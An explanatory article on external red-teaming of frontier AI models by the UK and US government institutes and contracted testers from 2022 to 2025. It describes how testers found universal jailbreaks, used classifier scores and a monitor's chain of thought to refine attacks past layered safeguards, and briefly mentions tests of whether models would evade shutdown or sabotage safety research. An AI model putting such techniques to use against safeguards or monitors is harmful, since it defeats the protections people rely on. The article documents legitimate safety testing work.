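# External red-teaming of frontier AI models by government institutes and contracted testers

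## What an external red-team engagement is and who takes part

Red teaming means searching for failures in a system by acting as an adversary would. Armies and computer-security firms did it long before AI developers. In AI, the system is usually a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day) or a product built on one, such as a chatbot or an agent that operates a computer for its user. Developers have their own red teams, but in an external engagement they give access to outside testers, who work for a government institute or for a specialist firm or nonprofit under contract. External testing before a model's release is usually called pre-deployment testing, though many teams continue testing after release.

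### What the testers are looking for

Outside teams test three rather different things, and public discussion often runs them together.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a company's network or talk a novice through a laboratory procedure that keeps going wrong. Testers often measure uplift, which is how much the model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with other tools such as a search engine. They want to see the model at its strongest, so they usually work with its protections reduced. For example, in early 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, put seven language models into two purpose-built computer networks and measured how far each could get through a long sequence of attack steps.

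In a test of safeguards, testers try to get answers they know the developer prohibits. Safeguards are the protections against misuse: the model's trained refusals, filters on input and output, monitoring, and account bans. The most serious possible finding is a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards for all or nearly all prohibited requests in an area.

Testers also study how the model behaves when nobody is attacking it, by giving it an ordinary task with an opportunity to misbehave. In April 2026, for example, UK AISI published work on whether models would sabotage AI safety research.

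A result on one of these is weak evidence about the others. A model may be able to plan a cyberattack but refuse nearly everyone who asks for one and never start one on its own. A weak model may be harmless even with no safeguards. Misuse requires both a capable model and a way past any safeguards, so a reader who hears that testers "broke" a model needs to know whether they tested its capabilities or its safeguards.

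### Searching and counting

Testers can run a fixed set of tasks, written beforehand and scored the same way for every model. They can also run an open-ended engagement, in which they investigate an area such as biology or cybersecurity and choose their methods as they go.

DualChem is a recent fixed set of 600 chemistry questions that the data company Scale AI built in partnership with the US government's testing center. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that experts chose the questions and evaluators with doctorates reviewed them. Scale kept the questions private because models learn tests that circulate widely. It then ran about 30 frontier models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly, while the best reached about 67 per cent. Even when a model recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose, it answered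 in most cases. Figures like these let a government compare models on equal terms. But earlier sets had concentrated on openly harmful requests, so Scale built DualChem from realistic questions whose purpose is ambiguous. Even a perfect score on the older sets would not have shown how a model handled such questions.

Suppose, to illustrate the trade-off, that a bookshop has a chatbot that must never reveal the murderer in a detective novel. One tester writes 500 questions that customers might ask and finds that the chatbot reveals the murderer in 10 of its answers. The failure rate is 2 per cent, and the true rate for questions of this sort can be estimated at between about 1 and 3.6 per cent. A second tester gets two days and no script. She asks for plot summaries, then for character sketches, and late on the second day for a crossword based on the last chapter. The chatbot writes one that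 has the murderer's name as an answer.

The shop now knows that its chatbot can fail in a way that none of the 500 questions touched, but not how often this will happen. The colleague made perhaps 140 attempts, and one success in 140 is not a failure rate, because she chose each attempt based on the one before and they are not a sample of what customers ask. She could repeat the crossword request 50 times to learn how reliably that trick works, but she still would not know how many other tricks there are. If she had found no leak, the shop would have learned only that one person looked for two days without finding one. The sensible next step is to add crosswords to the fixed set, to measure the failure rate for them too.

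Much real testing falls somewhere in between. For example, specialists may try their own realistic tasks on a model and judge how much it helps them. OpenAI treats this as a separate category, called subject-matter expert probing.

### The government institutes

UK AISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, describes its original concerns as security risks, such as AI-assisted chemical or biological weapons, and the possibility that humanity could lose control of a superintelligent system. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Meyer's headline overstates the change, judging by the tests for misalignment and sabotage that the institute has kept publishing since, which address the concern about loss of control.

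AISI says it has over 100 technical staff. It works with developers to give governments a better understanding of AI's risks and to help the developers make their systems more secure, according to *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. Its advisory role has brought it close to the top of government. In July 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, moved responsibility for it from the science department to the Cabinet Office (*Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). That November, Burnham read a parliamentary committee part of a letter in which AISI warned, while stressing its uncertainty, that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee them. In the same letter, AISI found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace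 human control, calls for global action* (2026).

The American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. NIST (2024) traces it to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By late October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Most of its published testing predates that last change, and CAISI remains the more convenient name.

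NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the center's mandate. The center is industry's main contact in the US government for testing. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, emphasizing "demonstrable risks" in cyber, biology and chemical weapons. It also assesses rival countries' systems and is meant to guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. Because the center has a duty to promote the industry it evaluates, it has mixed incentives to find faults. The interests coincide at least on security, where NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) presents the red-teaming as protection of American companies against malicious hackers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the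 center in August 2024, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

The center does this work on $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). One director lost the job within days of starting in April 2026, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. Two unnamed former officials told the reporter that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political pressure could alter or mute the center's findings, while others think that being closer to the president might bring it more money and standing. The claim about reporting to the White House rests on those two former officials, so it deserves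 more caution than the information about the budget and the vacancies.

Neither institute can compel a developer to hand over a model, and in September 2026 Anthropic released one without prior UK testing, as eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported. Other countries take part on a smaller scale. Australia's AI Safety Institute shares research findings with the UK institute, and an international network of such bodies met in Seoul in 2026 to work on common evaluation practice.

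### Contracted partners and developers

Contracted partners are firms and nonprofits that a developer engages to test its models. Irregular specialises in AI and cybersecurity, for example, and Apollo Research in testing whether models deceive the people they work for. Partners have only the rights their contracts give them. In return for their work, they can receive income, early access to a model, or findings they can publish. Those hoping for another contract have some reason to stay on good terms with the developer. The work of public and private testers also overlaps. UK AISI has published cyber research with Irregular, and Scale AI built DualChem for government use.

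Developers use external red-teaming to find vulnerabilities before criminals do and to draw on expertise they lack. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits the government teams with expertise in intelligence analysis and in threat modelling, which means working out who might attack and how. It contrasts these teams with public bug bounties, which pay anyone who reports a flaw. Bounties bring in many varied reports from a wide pool of people, while expert teams are better at finding subtle attacks that require deep technical knowledge.

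Companies also have reputational reasons to take part. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), published the same day as Anthropic's post, lists "accountability and trust" among the benefits of outside analysis. Both posts describe faults in some detail, which counts in their favour, but neither gives the number of attacks that still worked at the time of publication. Companies have a political interest too. OpenAI has argued that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems through a stronger CAISI, as part of a single national regime, which a company would find easier to work under than a different set of rules in every state.

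In practice, the developer decides who gets access, which version of the model they test and for how long, and what to do about the results.

### The layers of a safeguard system

Safeguards come in layers, and the results of a test depend heavily on which layers the testers can switch off. Arrangements differ between companies, but in a well-defended chatbot, a separate model called a classifier typically reads the conversation first and flags or blocks prohibited content. If the message gets through, the main model may still refuse, because its developer trained it to. If the model answers, another classifier may check the answer before the user sees it. The company also monitors accounts over time and bans those that are flagged too often.

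When three layers of defence each miss one attack in ten, one attack in a thousand gets past all three if their misses are independent. An adversary looks for a message that all three miss for the same reason, and the calculation does not apply to such a message. Government testers found weaknesses of roughly this kind in Anthropic's defences, including disguised requests that the classifiers failed to detect.

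When every safeguard is active, testers learn very little from a failed attack. They cannot tell which layer stopped it, and a strong filter may be hiding weaknesses in the model that the next change to the filter will expose. Anthropic therefore gave the two institutes a range of configurations, from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded, so that they could develop an attack on the unprotected model and then adapt it to each added defence. Some of these were helpful-only models, which are trained to answer any request. Testers can use such a model to see what the system could do without refusals, and can compare its answers with jailbroken ones, which may sound alarming and still be useless to a criminal. Testers who send prohibited requests all day would also soon have their accounts banned, so OpenAI turned off its banning system for UK AISI.

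These conditions make the test less like a real attack. OpenAI has made this point itself, noting that outsiders lack access to its unpublished tools and safeguard designs and risk a ban while they work on an attack. The point is fair, but it covers only the difficulty of discovering an attack. Once a jailbreak leaks, a stranger may be able to copy it in a minute, even if experts needed weeks of privileged access to develop it.

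### From agreement to publication

An engagement begins with the two sides agreeing on the area to test and what will count as a failure. OpenAI's 2025 work with UK AISI covered biological misuse as OpenAI's own policies defined it. The developer then gives the testers access to a model, often a checkpoint (a version saved during training) that differs from the one it finally releases. It may also supply design documents, lists of prohibited requests and prototypes of new safeguards.

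The testers then search for successful attacks, by hand and increasingly with software that refines attacks automatically. Anthropic let the institutes see its classifiers' scores as they worked. With scores, a tester can see whether a blocked attempt came closer to succeeding than the last one, and can improve the attack step by step.

Testers report what they find to the developer in private, and the developer decides how to fix it. OpenAI took no more than one business day to fix two flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent. Anthropic restructured its safeguard architecture after one universal jailbreak, because a patch for that one method would have left similar ones open. The testers then try again, since a fix can fail or create a new flaw. Both companies say that repeated rounds are more useful than a single evaluation, but a short test just before a launch may leave no time for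 a second round.

Publication comes last, if at all. Developers usually summarise outside tests in a system card, the document that reports their own safety testing of a model, and the institutes sometimes publish their own accounts. Both leave out details that would let a reader repeat an attack. In September 2025, UK AISI and NIST each published a few paragraphs that gave almost no detail and sent readers to the companies' posts, so the public learned what government testers had found from the companies they had tested. By August 2026, members of Congress were asking why CAISI had stopped releasing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. NIST still lists new CAISI guidance, including a draft on measuring uplift that is open for comment until 22 February 2027. The 2026 assessments it lists are all of Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

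## 2022 to 2024: from experts invited by developers to the first government tests

In 2022 a developer that wanted outside testers had to find them itself. OpenAI did so that spring for its image generator DALL·E 2, and then on a larger scale for GPT-4, the language model it released in March 2023. By the end of 2024 the British and American governments had their own testing teams, which had tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their public release.

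### The experts who probed GPT-4

OpenAI hired about 50 people to test GPT-4 over six months. For *OpenAI's red team* (2023), Murgia interviewed more than a dozen of them, who were academics, teachers, lawyers, risk analysts and security researchers, mostly based in the United States and Europe. Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi, was the only African tester. Each person spent 10 to 40 hours on the model, and most of those interviewed earned about $100 an hour. The whole group therefore spent at most about 2,000 hours, or about one person's working year, on topics ranging from chemical weapons to plagiarism.

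Some testers had more than a customer's access. Lauren Kahn, who studies unintended conflict at the Council on Foreign Relations, spent about 10 hours on GPT-4, mostly on a "non-safety" version, as Gaulkin reported in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do* (2023). Because that version rarely refused, she could test the upper limit of the information it could provide on obscure security topics. She wanted to know whether it was much more dangerous than Google. Nobody rigorously compared the two, so her answer was an expert's impression rather than a measurement of uplift.

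In one test, Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, got GPT-4 to suggest a compound that could act as a chemical weapon. He then connected it to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, and it found a place to make the compound. Murgia does not report whether anyone checked that the compound would work. The experiment showed that testing the model alone could miss what it could do with tools. OpenAI began offering such tools to customers soon after the launch.

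The testers' conclusions about weapons in general were milder. They thought the main danger was that GPT-4 could save time by finding public but hard-to-locate information and putting it in a form that a non-expert could follow. Yong-Bee Lim of the Council on Strategic Risks told Gaulkin that the model did not seem to provide the scientific steps between acquiring materials and producing and distributing a weapon. Kahn "didn't think it was that scary", though she told Murgia that she had not expected such a detailed how-to when she asked about cyberattacks on military systems. Her surprise is compatible with thinking that the model's answers add little to what a determined attacker already has, but ten hours is a short time in which to settle that question.

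Other testers found more ordinary faults. Roya Pakzad, a human rights researcher, found that GPT-4 made up more names, numbers and events in Farsi than in English, and that stereotypes about marginalised groups persisted in later versions. Paul Röttger, who works on detecting online hate speech, tried to get the model to produce violent and extremist content. According to Sifted, he reported what worked, OpenAI fixed it and he tried again. Kahn and other security testers saw the answers become considerably safer over the months. OpenAI conceded in the system card attached to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that its protections were limited and in some cases brittle.

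OpenAI also gave early access to GPT-4 to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR. The center tested whether the model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, and found it ineffective at all three. But its staff could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task), and they did not get the final version.

Several testers thought the exercise should have gone further. Aviv Ovadya of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told Marketplace so in *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, "red team" member says*. Heather Frase, who had experience testing major defence systems, argued that testing should continue after release because systems behave differently once people use them.

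### Anthropic's biology project

Anthropic tested one subject, biological risk, in more depth. *Frontier Threats Red Teaming for AI Safety*, published in July 2023, describes six months of work in which biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours trying to get harmful biological information from the company's model. They used a secure interface without the monitoring and enforcement that applied to the public product. Their hours were close to four times the most time any one GPT-4 tester spent on that model.

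The experts found that the model could sometimes give accurate, detailed and useful answers at an expert level, infrequently in most of the areas they studied but more often in some. Larger models did better, and Anthropic expected access to tools to help them further. It concluded that a model without protections could help someone misuse biology more than the internet alone could. The effect was probably small at the time, Anthropic judged, but might become a real danger within two to three years. It also reported that changes in training reduced the harmful answers, and that classifiers could make it harder to collect the long chain of expert advice needed for a weapon.

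Outsiders could hardly check any of this because Anthropic understandably withheld the details. The forecast was an extrapolation from expert judgement, and no one had run a controlled trial of uplift. The prediction that models would become more capable has held up well. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that models had overtaken PhD-level experts on open-ended questions and on troubleshooting laboratory work. It is much harder to test whether that ability has made an attack more likely.

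### Promises in Washington and at Bletchley Park

On 21 July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments to the White House to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, for risks in areas including biology and cybersecurity. Eight more companies joined in September. The commitments did not specify how much time or access the outside experts would get, so a company could have met them by having a few experts test a system for a few days.

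The British government wanted its own staff to have access to the models. In June 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. That autumn the government asked developers to describe their safety policies ahead of a summit at Bletchley Park. Anthropic's reply, *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries*, dated 5 October, covered nine areas, including red teaming and model evaluations.

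At the summit in November, 28 countries, including China, signed a general declaration on AI safety. A smaller group of 11 countries and the leading companies, including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations, according to UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024). UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* says more cautiously that the parties "recognised the importance of collaborating" on tests of the next generation of models. This wording did not require companies to hand over unreleased models by any particular date. Ministers had led people to expect more, and the difference caused trouble within months.

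### The argument over access

UK AISI announced on 5 February 2024 that it had begun testing models before their release. Four days later it published its approach to evaluations, which would cover misuse, effects on society, autonomous systems, and the strength of safeguards. It planned to use automated tests, expert red teaming, human uplift trials, and tasks in which the model acts as an agent. This was a much wider programme than any developer had offered its invited experts, and most of it would work better with early access to models.

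The Financial Times reported in February that the companies wanted to know which tests the institute would run, how long they would take and what would happen if it found a fault. In April Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had still not given the institute access to models before release, and that only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to such access. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Nick Clegg of Meta objected to companies having to jump through hoops in every jurisdiction, and said that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

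Ian Hogarth, the chair of the British institute, gave a more positive account in May. In the *Fourth progress report* he wrote of "real engagement from the leading companies" on testing before deployment, and said the institute had already tested one frontier model, which he did not name, before its release. One completed test and several unfinished negotiations would fit both accounts. The companies' practical objections were reasonable, though they could have raised them before Bletchley. Moving a launch date is expensive, and nobody had yet agreed what a government test consisted of.

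### UK AISI's first results

UK AISI published its first results on 20 May 2024, from tests it had run in April. *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* covers five language models from major developers, identified only as Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. All five were already public, so the institute did not need any developer's promise of early access. It gave each developer the detailed findings on its own model, but customers could not tell which model had done badly.

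In chemistry and biology, the institute asked the models more than 600 privately written free-response questions. Experts with doctorates or relevant work experience answered questions from the same set, with web search and up to an hour for each. Most of the models did about as well as the experts. However, the comparison included few experts, with two answering the basic biology questions and three answering the advanced chemistry questions.

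Another language model graded most of the answers, and the institute checked its grades against those of human graders. The model marked as correct fewer than 1 per cent of the answers that humans had judged incorrect. It was less reliable on partly correct answers. Its agreement with the humans was 0.52, compared with 0.8 among the humans themselves, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The counts of fully correct answers are therefore more reliable than the counts of partly correct ones.

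The institute tested cybersecurity skills with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into or decode something to find a hidden piece of text. The best models solved more than half of 83 challenges written for high-school students, but made little progress on 12 written for university students. The institute also wrote ten more challenges itself, to be sure no model had seen the answers in training, and the models did about as well on these as on the public ones. As software agents, two models completed between 20 and 40 per cent of tasks that take a human expert less than an hour. No model completed any of the longest tasks, which could take a person four to 20 hours.

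The worst results were for the models' safeguards. The institute published results for four of the five models, using a public set of harmful requests and a private one. When testers made the requests without an attack, the models mostly refused, though Green complied with up to 28 per cent of the private requests. The testers then developed one fairly basic attack for each model, tuned it on a small set of questions and tried it on others. They used the same interface as paying customers. When they made five attempts at each request, every model complied at least once with almost every request.

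The institute also tried to measure the quality of the answers it got this way. Because it had no answer key for the harmful requests, it applied the attacks to harmless questions on similar subjects and found no substantial drop in correct answers. The harmful answers were therefore probably of normal quality too, but this evidence is indirect, since a model could answer general chemistry questions correctly and still be vague about a weapon.

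Cybersecurity Dive reported that the tests had shown the safeguards in five models to be ineffective, but the published safeguard results covered only four. A small government team with ordinary access and simple methods got past the safeguards in all four, which suggests that a moderately skilled outsider could have done the same.

### From agreements to joint tests

Access improved in June 2024, when UK AISI tested a nearly final version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. UK AISI shared its results with the American institute. In *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum inferred that the access had been shallow, because Anthropic described its techniques for getting answers without refusals as internal and did not mention sharing them. Anthropic may have shared them without saying so, but the critic was right to worry more broadly that testers with shallow access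 may fail to draw out an ability that users with more time and better techniques will eventually find.

In August Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum with the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. The memoranda set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements*. The institute would also suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with its British counterpart. The two institutes had agreed in April to test models jointly and share access to them, which partly addressed Clegg's complaint about separate requirements in each country.

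The institutes' first joint test to produce a public report was of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. They gave Anthropic their initial findings before the release and published their findings four weeks after it. The test covered biology, cybersecurity, software and AI development, and safeguards. Their test of OpenAI's o1 followed in December and covered the same areas except safeguards. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, specialists from the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped the American team test o1.

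NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* lists four methods. The testers asked the model questions with known answers, gave it tasks to carry out as an agent, had scientists watch it work, and tried to jailbreak it. Before the main run, they ran their tests on separate practice tasks, checked the results for faults that were holding the model back, and corrected their prompts and tools, because a poor set-up can make a model look less capable than it is.

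The main numbers are below, with the best comparison model's score in brackets. On each cyber challenge, a model gets credit if it succeeds at least once in ten attempts, because a real attacker could also keep trying.

| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public cyber challenges | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| UK: cyber tasks at "technical non-expert" level | 90% (82%) | 79% (90%) |
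| UK: cyber tasks at "apprentice" level | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
| US: improving machine-learning models, where 100% is the best human result | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| UK: software engineering tasks | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| UK: general reasoning tasks | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

Many of these differences are tiny. The November test had 14 apprentice-level tasks, so Claude's lead of 36 to 29 per cent was one task. On the 40 American challenges, it solved one fewer than the best comparison model. o1's lead on those challenges was larger, at four tasks over the best comparison model, and it solved three cryptography tasks that no other model had solved.

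The same model could also score differently from one month to the next. The upgraded Claude served as a comparison model in the o1 test, where its apprentice-level score rose from 36 to 46 per cent, on 13 tasks instead of 14. Its score on the nine machine-learning tasks fell from 57 per cent to at most 49 after the American team changed the limits on each attempt. The technical report on o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) also gives o1's apprentice-level score as 46 per cent in a summary but 36 per cent in the detailed results, and NIST's public account uses the lower figure. The results support the conclusion that both models were roughly level with their best rivals in most areas, but they are too inconsistent for a finer ranking.

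In biology, the American team used a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical research. Claude scored well below human experts on cloning procedures, laboratory protocols and scientific figures, about level with them on tables, and slightly above them on DNA and protein sequences when it had software tools. Without the tools it did much worse on sequences, which is consistent with White's experiment with GPT-4. When the team tested o1, it also made some of the questions open-ended, and most scores fell, so part of the earlier success probably came from eliminating wrong options. The British team withheld its biology results both times. The institute explained in *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* that its results often contain sensitive material, but as a result the public saw least of the British work in one of the areas that worried governments most.

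The British cyber specialists also worked with Claude on tasks it had failed alone, to find out how much help it needed. They gave it hints or corrected its course. On one hard task, it consistently found two of the three weaknesses but could not exploit the one at the core of the task, even with further hints. On another, it drew up a correct plan once it understood the task but could not carry it out. A pass-or-fail score would not have shown how close the model came. However, this kind of testing is slow, and it covered only three tasks.

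### Claude's safeguards and the printed caveats

The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards did little better than those of the anonymous models in May. UK AISI tested them with an unmodified attack that it had developed against the previous version. In their technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report that the upgraded version complied with a public set of harmful requests 78 per cent of the time on a single attempt, against 99 per cent for the previous one. Given five attempts, the upgraded version complied at least once with 98 per cent of the requests. The attack had almost no effect on its score on a set of hard science questions. A second, very simple attack raised its compliance with harmful agent tasks from 13 to 84 per cent.

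Since a language model graded these answers, the British team read at least 80 randomly chosen compliant answers for each combination of model, attack and question set. They agreed with the grader more than 90 per cent of the time, even in the worst case. The American team, working separately and mostly with public jailbreaks, also got the model to comply with most harmful requests in every category it tried. Because the two teams used different graders, grading errors are unlikely to explain their shared conclusion.

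The institutes warned against reading the fall from 99 to 78 per cent on a single attempt as progress by Anthropic, because an attack tuned on one model tends to work less well on another. The tests covered only the protections built into the model, not account bans or other measures outside it, and the institutes said they could not draw conclusions about the overall risk.

In both reports they also cautioned that the results did not indicate whether a model was "safe or appropriate for release". They called the findings preliminary and said they had a "limited period of access", but did not give its length. They expected users to find techniques that the tests had missed. They had also spent far less on running the models than a person would cost for the same work, so a user with a bigger budget might get more out of the models.

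The institutes received an early version of o1 that lacked some of the protections planned for release and often made errors when it called software tools or formatted its answers. They adapted their software to help it recover from these errors, which may still be why o1 did worse than Claude on the software engineering tasks. The institutes made no claims about any other version. UK AISI said it could not determine the upper limit of o1's cyber abilities in the time it had.

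The limit on the length of each attempt mattered more than it first seemed to. In the Claude test, the American team stopped each attempt at the 40 cyber challenges after 100 messages. Halving that number lowered Claude's success rate by less than one percentage point, so the team expected a higher limit to have a modest effect. A month later, the team noticed that o1 kept solving challenges after other models had levelled off. By 2026, AISI had found that raising such limits changed both the measured ability of agents and the apparent speed of progress. Later testers have relaxed the limit, and models have since surpassed these scores. In 2025, they began completing cyber tasks that usually require more than ten years of experience.

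### What the testers asked for

Two days after the release of the upgraded Claude, UK AISI published *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which set out what it needed from developers. The institute asked for a helpful-only model alongside the version meant for the public, the ability to turn safeguards on and off, and permission to fine-tune. It also wanted to hold regular technical discussions with each company's own evaluators and to see their results. It asked for guarantees that companies would not log its questions, because a company that did so could learn the test.

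The institute described three levels of testing. Automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checks and a report. A standard test, in which people adapt their methods to the model and develop new attacks, takes one to two weeks. Full red teaming by experts, perhaps with a trial of human uplift, can take several weeks. The institute would move up a level only if the lower-level tests found something surprising or concerning. It acknowledged that a lower-level test may miss an ability that would have justified a more intensive one.

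To save time before a launch, the institute wrote its tests and drafted its reports before it received the model. It was also considering doing most of the work on an earlier, similar model, though it did not yet know how similar the two would have to be. It argued that outside testers with no conflict of interest have a legitimacy that a company's own staff lack, and that state bodies can also draw on secret information about threats. Its experts either followed the defined steps of a scenario, such as a particular crime, or pursued a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, by whatever route the model offered. This took so much effort that they usually tested each scenario only once.

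*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), first published in November 2024, describes the process from the developer's side. The developer decides which risks matter most for a given model and chooses testers by profession, language or region to match. The pool had grown since GPT-4, with more than 100 external testers from 29 countries for GPT-4o, released in May 2024. The developer gives testers an early version without protections to help them discover new abilities, or a later one to help them find gaps in the protections. OpenAI acknowledged that the work is expensive, that findings may soon be out of date because they describe a model at one moment, and that fewer people will know enough to judge models' answers as the models improve.

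The two organisations agreed on much, including the value of testing a model without its protections, but differed over who should be in charge. OpenAI treated outside testing as a service that the developer designs for its own purposes, whereas UK AISI wanted to choose the risks and methods itself and keep parts of its tests from the company. The longer collaborations of 2025 provided much of the access on the institute's list. This removed the worst limits of the 2024 safeguard tests, which had relied mainly on old or public attacks and one brief examination of the model. It did not lengthen the time between a model's completion and its launch, which the company still decided.

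## 2025: red-teaming safeguards over months with inside access

On 12 September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of its past year's work with the American and British institutes. In 2024 the institutes had tested each new model for a limited period before its launch and then written a report. By the summer of 2025 they were attacking the companies' safeguards for months at a time, before and after launches, and the companies made repairs between rounds. OpenAI described UK AISI's work on its biological safeguards, which began in May, as ongoing and not tied to any one launch. Anthropic had started with consultations and later gave both institutes access at several stages of a model's development.

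Safeguards mattered more than they had a year earlier because, if they failed, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could confidently argue that its model knew too little to be dangerous. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which browses websites and operates a computer for its user. OpenAI said in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but would take precautions as if it could. A critic on the AI Lab Watch blog pointed out in *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* that OpenAI was for the first time calling a system safe because of its safeguards, rather than because it lacked dangerous abilities. Anthropic had introduced its own stricter protections in May.

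### What OpenAI gave the testers

OpenAI protects ChatGPT Agent against biological misuse in several stages. It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. A fast classifier checks whether a user's message, a result from a tool or a final answer concerns biology. If it does, a slower monitor, which is a reasoning model, assesses whether the content is too dangerous to show. Software and human reviewers also check conversations and ban offenders. In OpenAI's own tests, the fast classifier caught 96 per cent of the biological material. The monitor caught 84 per cent of the dangerous content in a set of deliberately hard examples, and about a third of what it flagged in that set was harmless.

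UK AISI received prototypes of these safeguards before OpenAI released them, so it could report weaknesses while engineers could still change the design. It also received helpful-only versions of the models, with some guardrails removed. Without the model's refusals, testers could test whether the monitor would catch a dangerous answer.

OpenAI shared with the testers its internal policy on biological misuse, which forbids help with weapons and detailed help with risky research that also has legitimate uses, but allows general scientific explanation. A tester who does not know this can spend days extracting an answer that the policy allows. Even specialists may have trouble judging what it forbids. In a separate campaign for ChatGPT Agent, red-teamers with relevant doctorates made 16 submissions that scored above OpenAI's risk thresholds. In each case, OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided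 on review that its policy allowed the content.

The testers could also read the monitor's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before reaching a decision. Suppose a bookshop adds a second model to check its chatbot's answers for spoilers. Testers who see only a refusal have to guess the reason for it, but the checker's chain of thought may show that it was checking for the murderer's name. They can then ask for answers that identify him by his job. When a spoiler gets through, the chain of thought shows whether the checker misread the answer or never considered whether it contained a spoiler.

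OpenAI also switched off selected protections, which let testers see where the system depended on a single layer. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tested ChatGPT Agent for OpenAI, called the monitoring of the agent's reasoning and tool use a potential single point of failure.

All this access was limited to the safeguards. The institute's researchers are not told how companies train their leading models, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

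### Attack and repair from May to August

The work began before ChatGPT Agent was ready, on OpenAI's o3 model with an earlier set of protections. OpenAI supplied the prohibited biology questions, and the testers looked for universal jailbreaks that would get the model to answer them. UK AISI and OpenAI met about once a week, sometimes with the engineers who could fix a particular problem, and OpenAI built custom test configurations in response to what the institute found. Over four rounds of attack and patching, government testers found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent.

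UK AISI had been unsure in 2024 how far work on an earlier model would apply to a new one. In this case, seven attacks carried over from o3, though OpenAI did not say whether any others had failed to carry over. When it published the system card on 17 July, OpenAI had patched all seven but was still planning to give the testers the updated system, so at least some of the checking had to wait until after the launch.

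The testers then turned to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August. OpenAI reported in the model's system card that UK AISI had found several jailbreaks that overcame the model's refusals without making it less capable. OpenAI's monitor flagged the content most of them produced, but one jailbreak got past every layer of safeguards. OpenAI was still patching that jailbreak when it published the card.

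By September UK AISI had sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, which led to three kinds of fix. Some required engineering changes to the product. For example, the institute found configurations in which malicious content could enter or leave the system without triggering moderation. Further training of the monitor would not have helped, because the content never reached it. Other reports described attacks that the monitoring had processed but misclassified. OpenAI trained some of its classifiers further, and used a collection of the institute's universal jailbreaks to measure whether its monitoring was improving. OpenAI also changed how it enforced its policies, but gave no examples.

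Configuration faults of this kind are easy to miss in a test of the model alone. UK AISI found them because it tested the whole product as a customer would use it, and OpenAI singled out this part of the work as especially useful.

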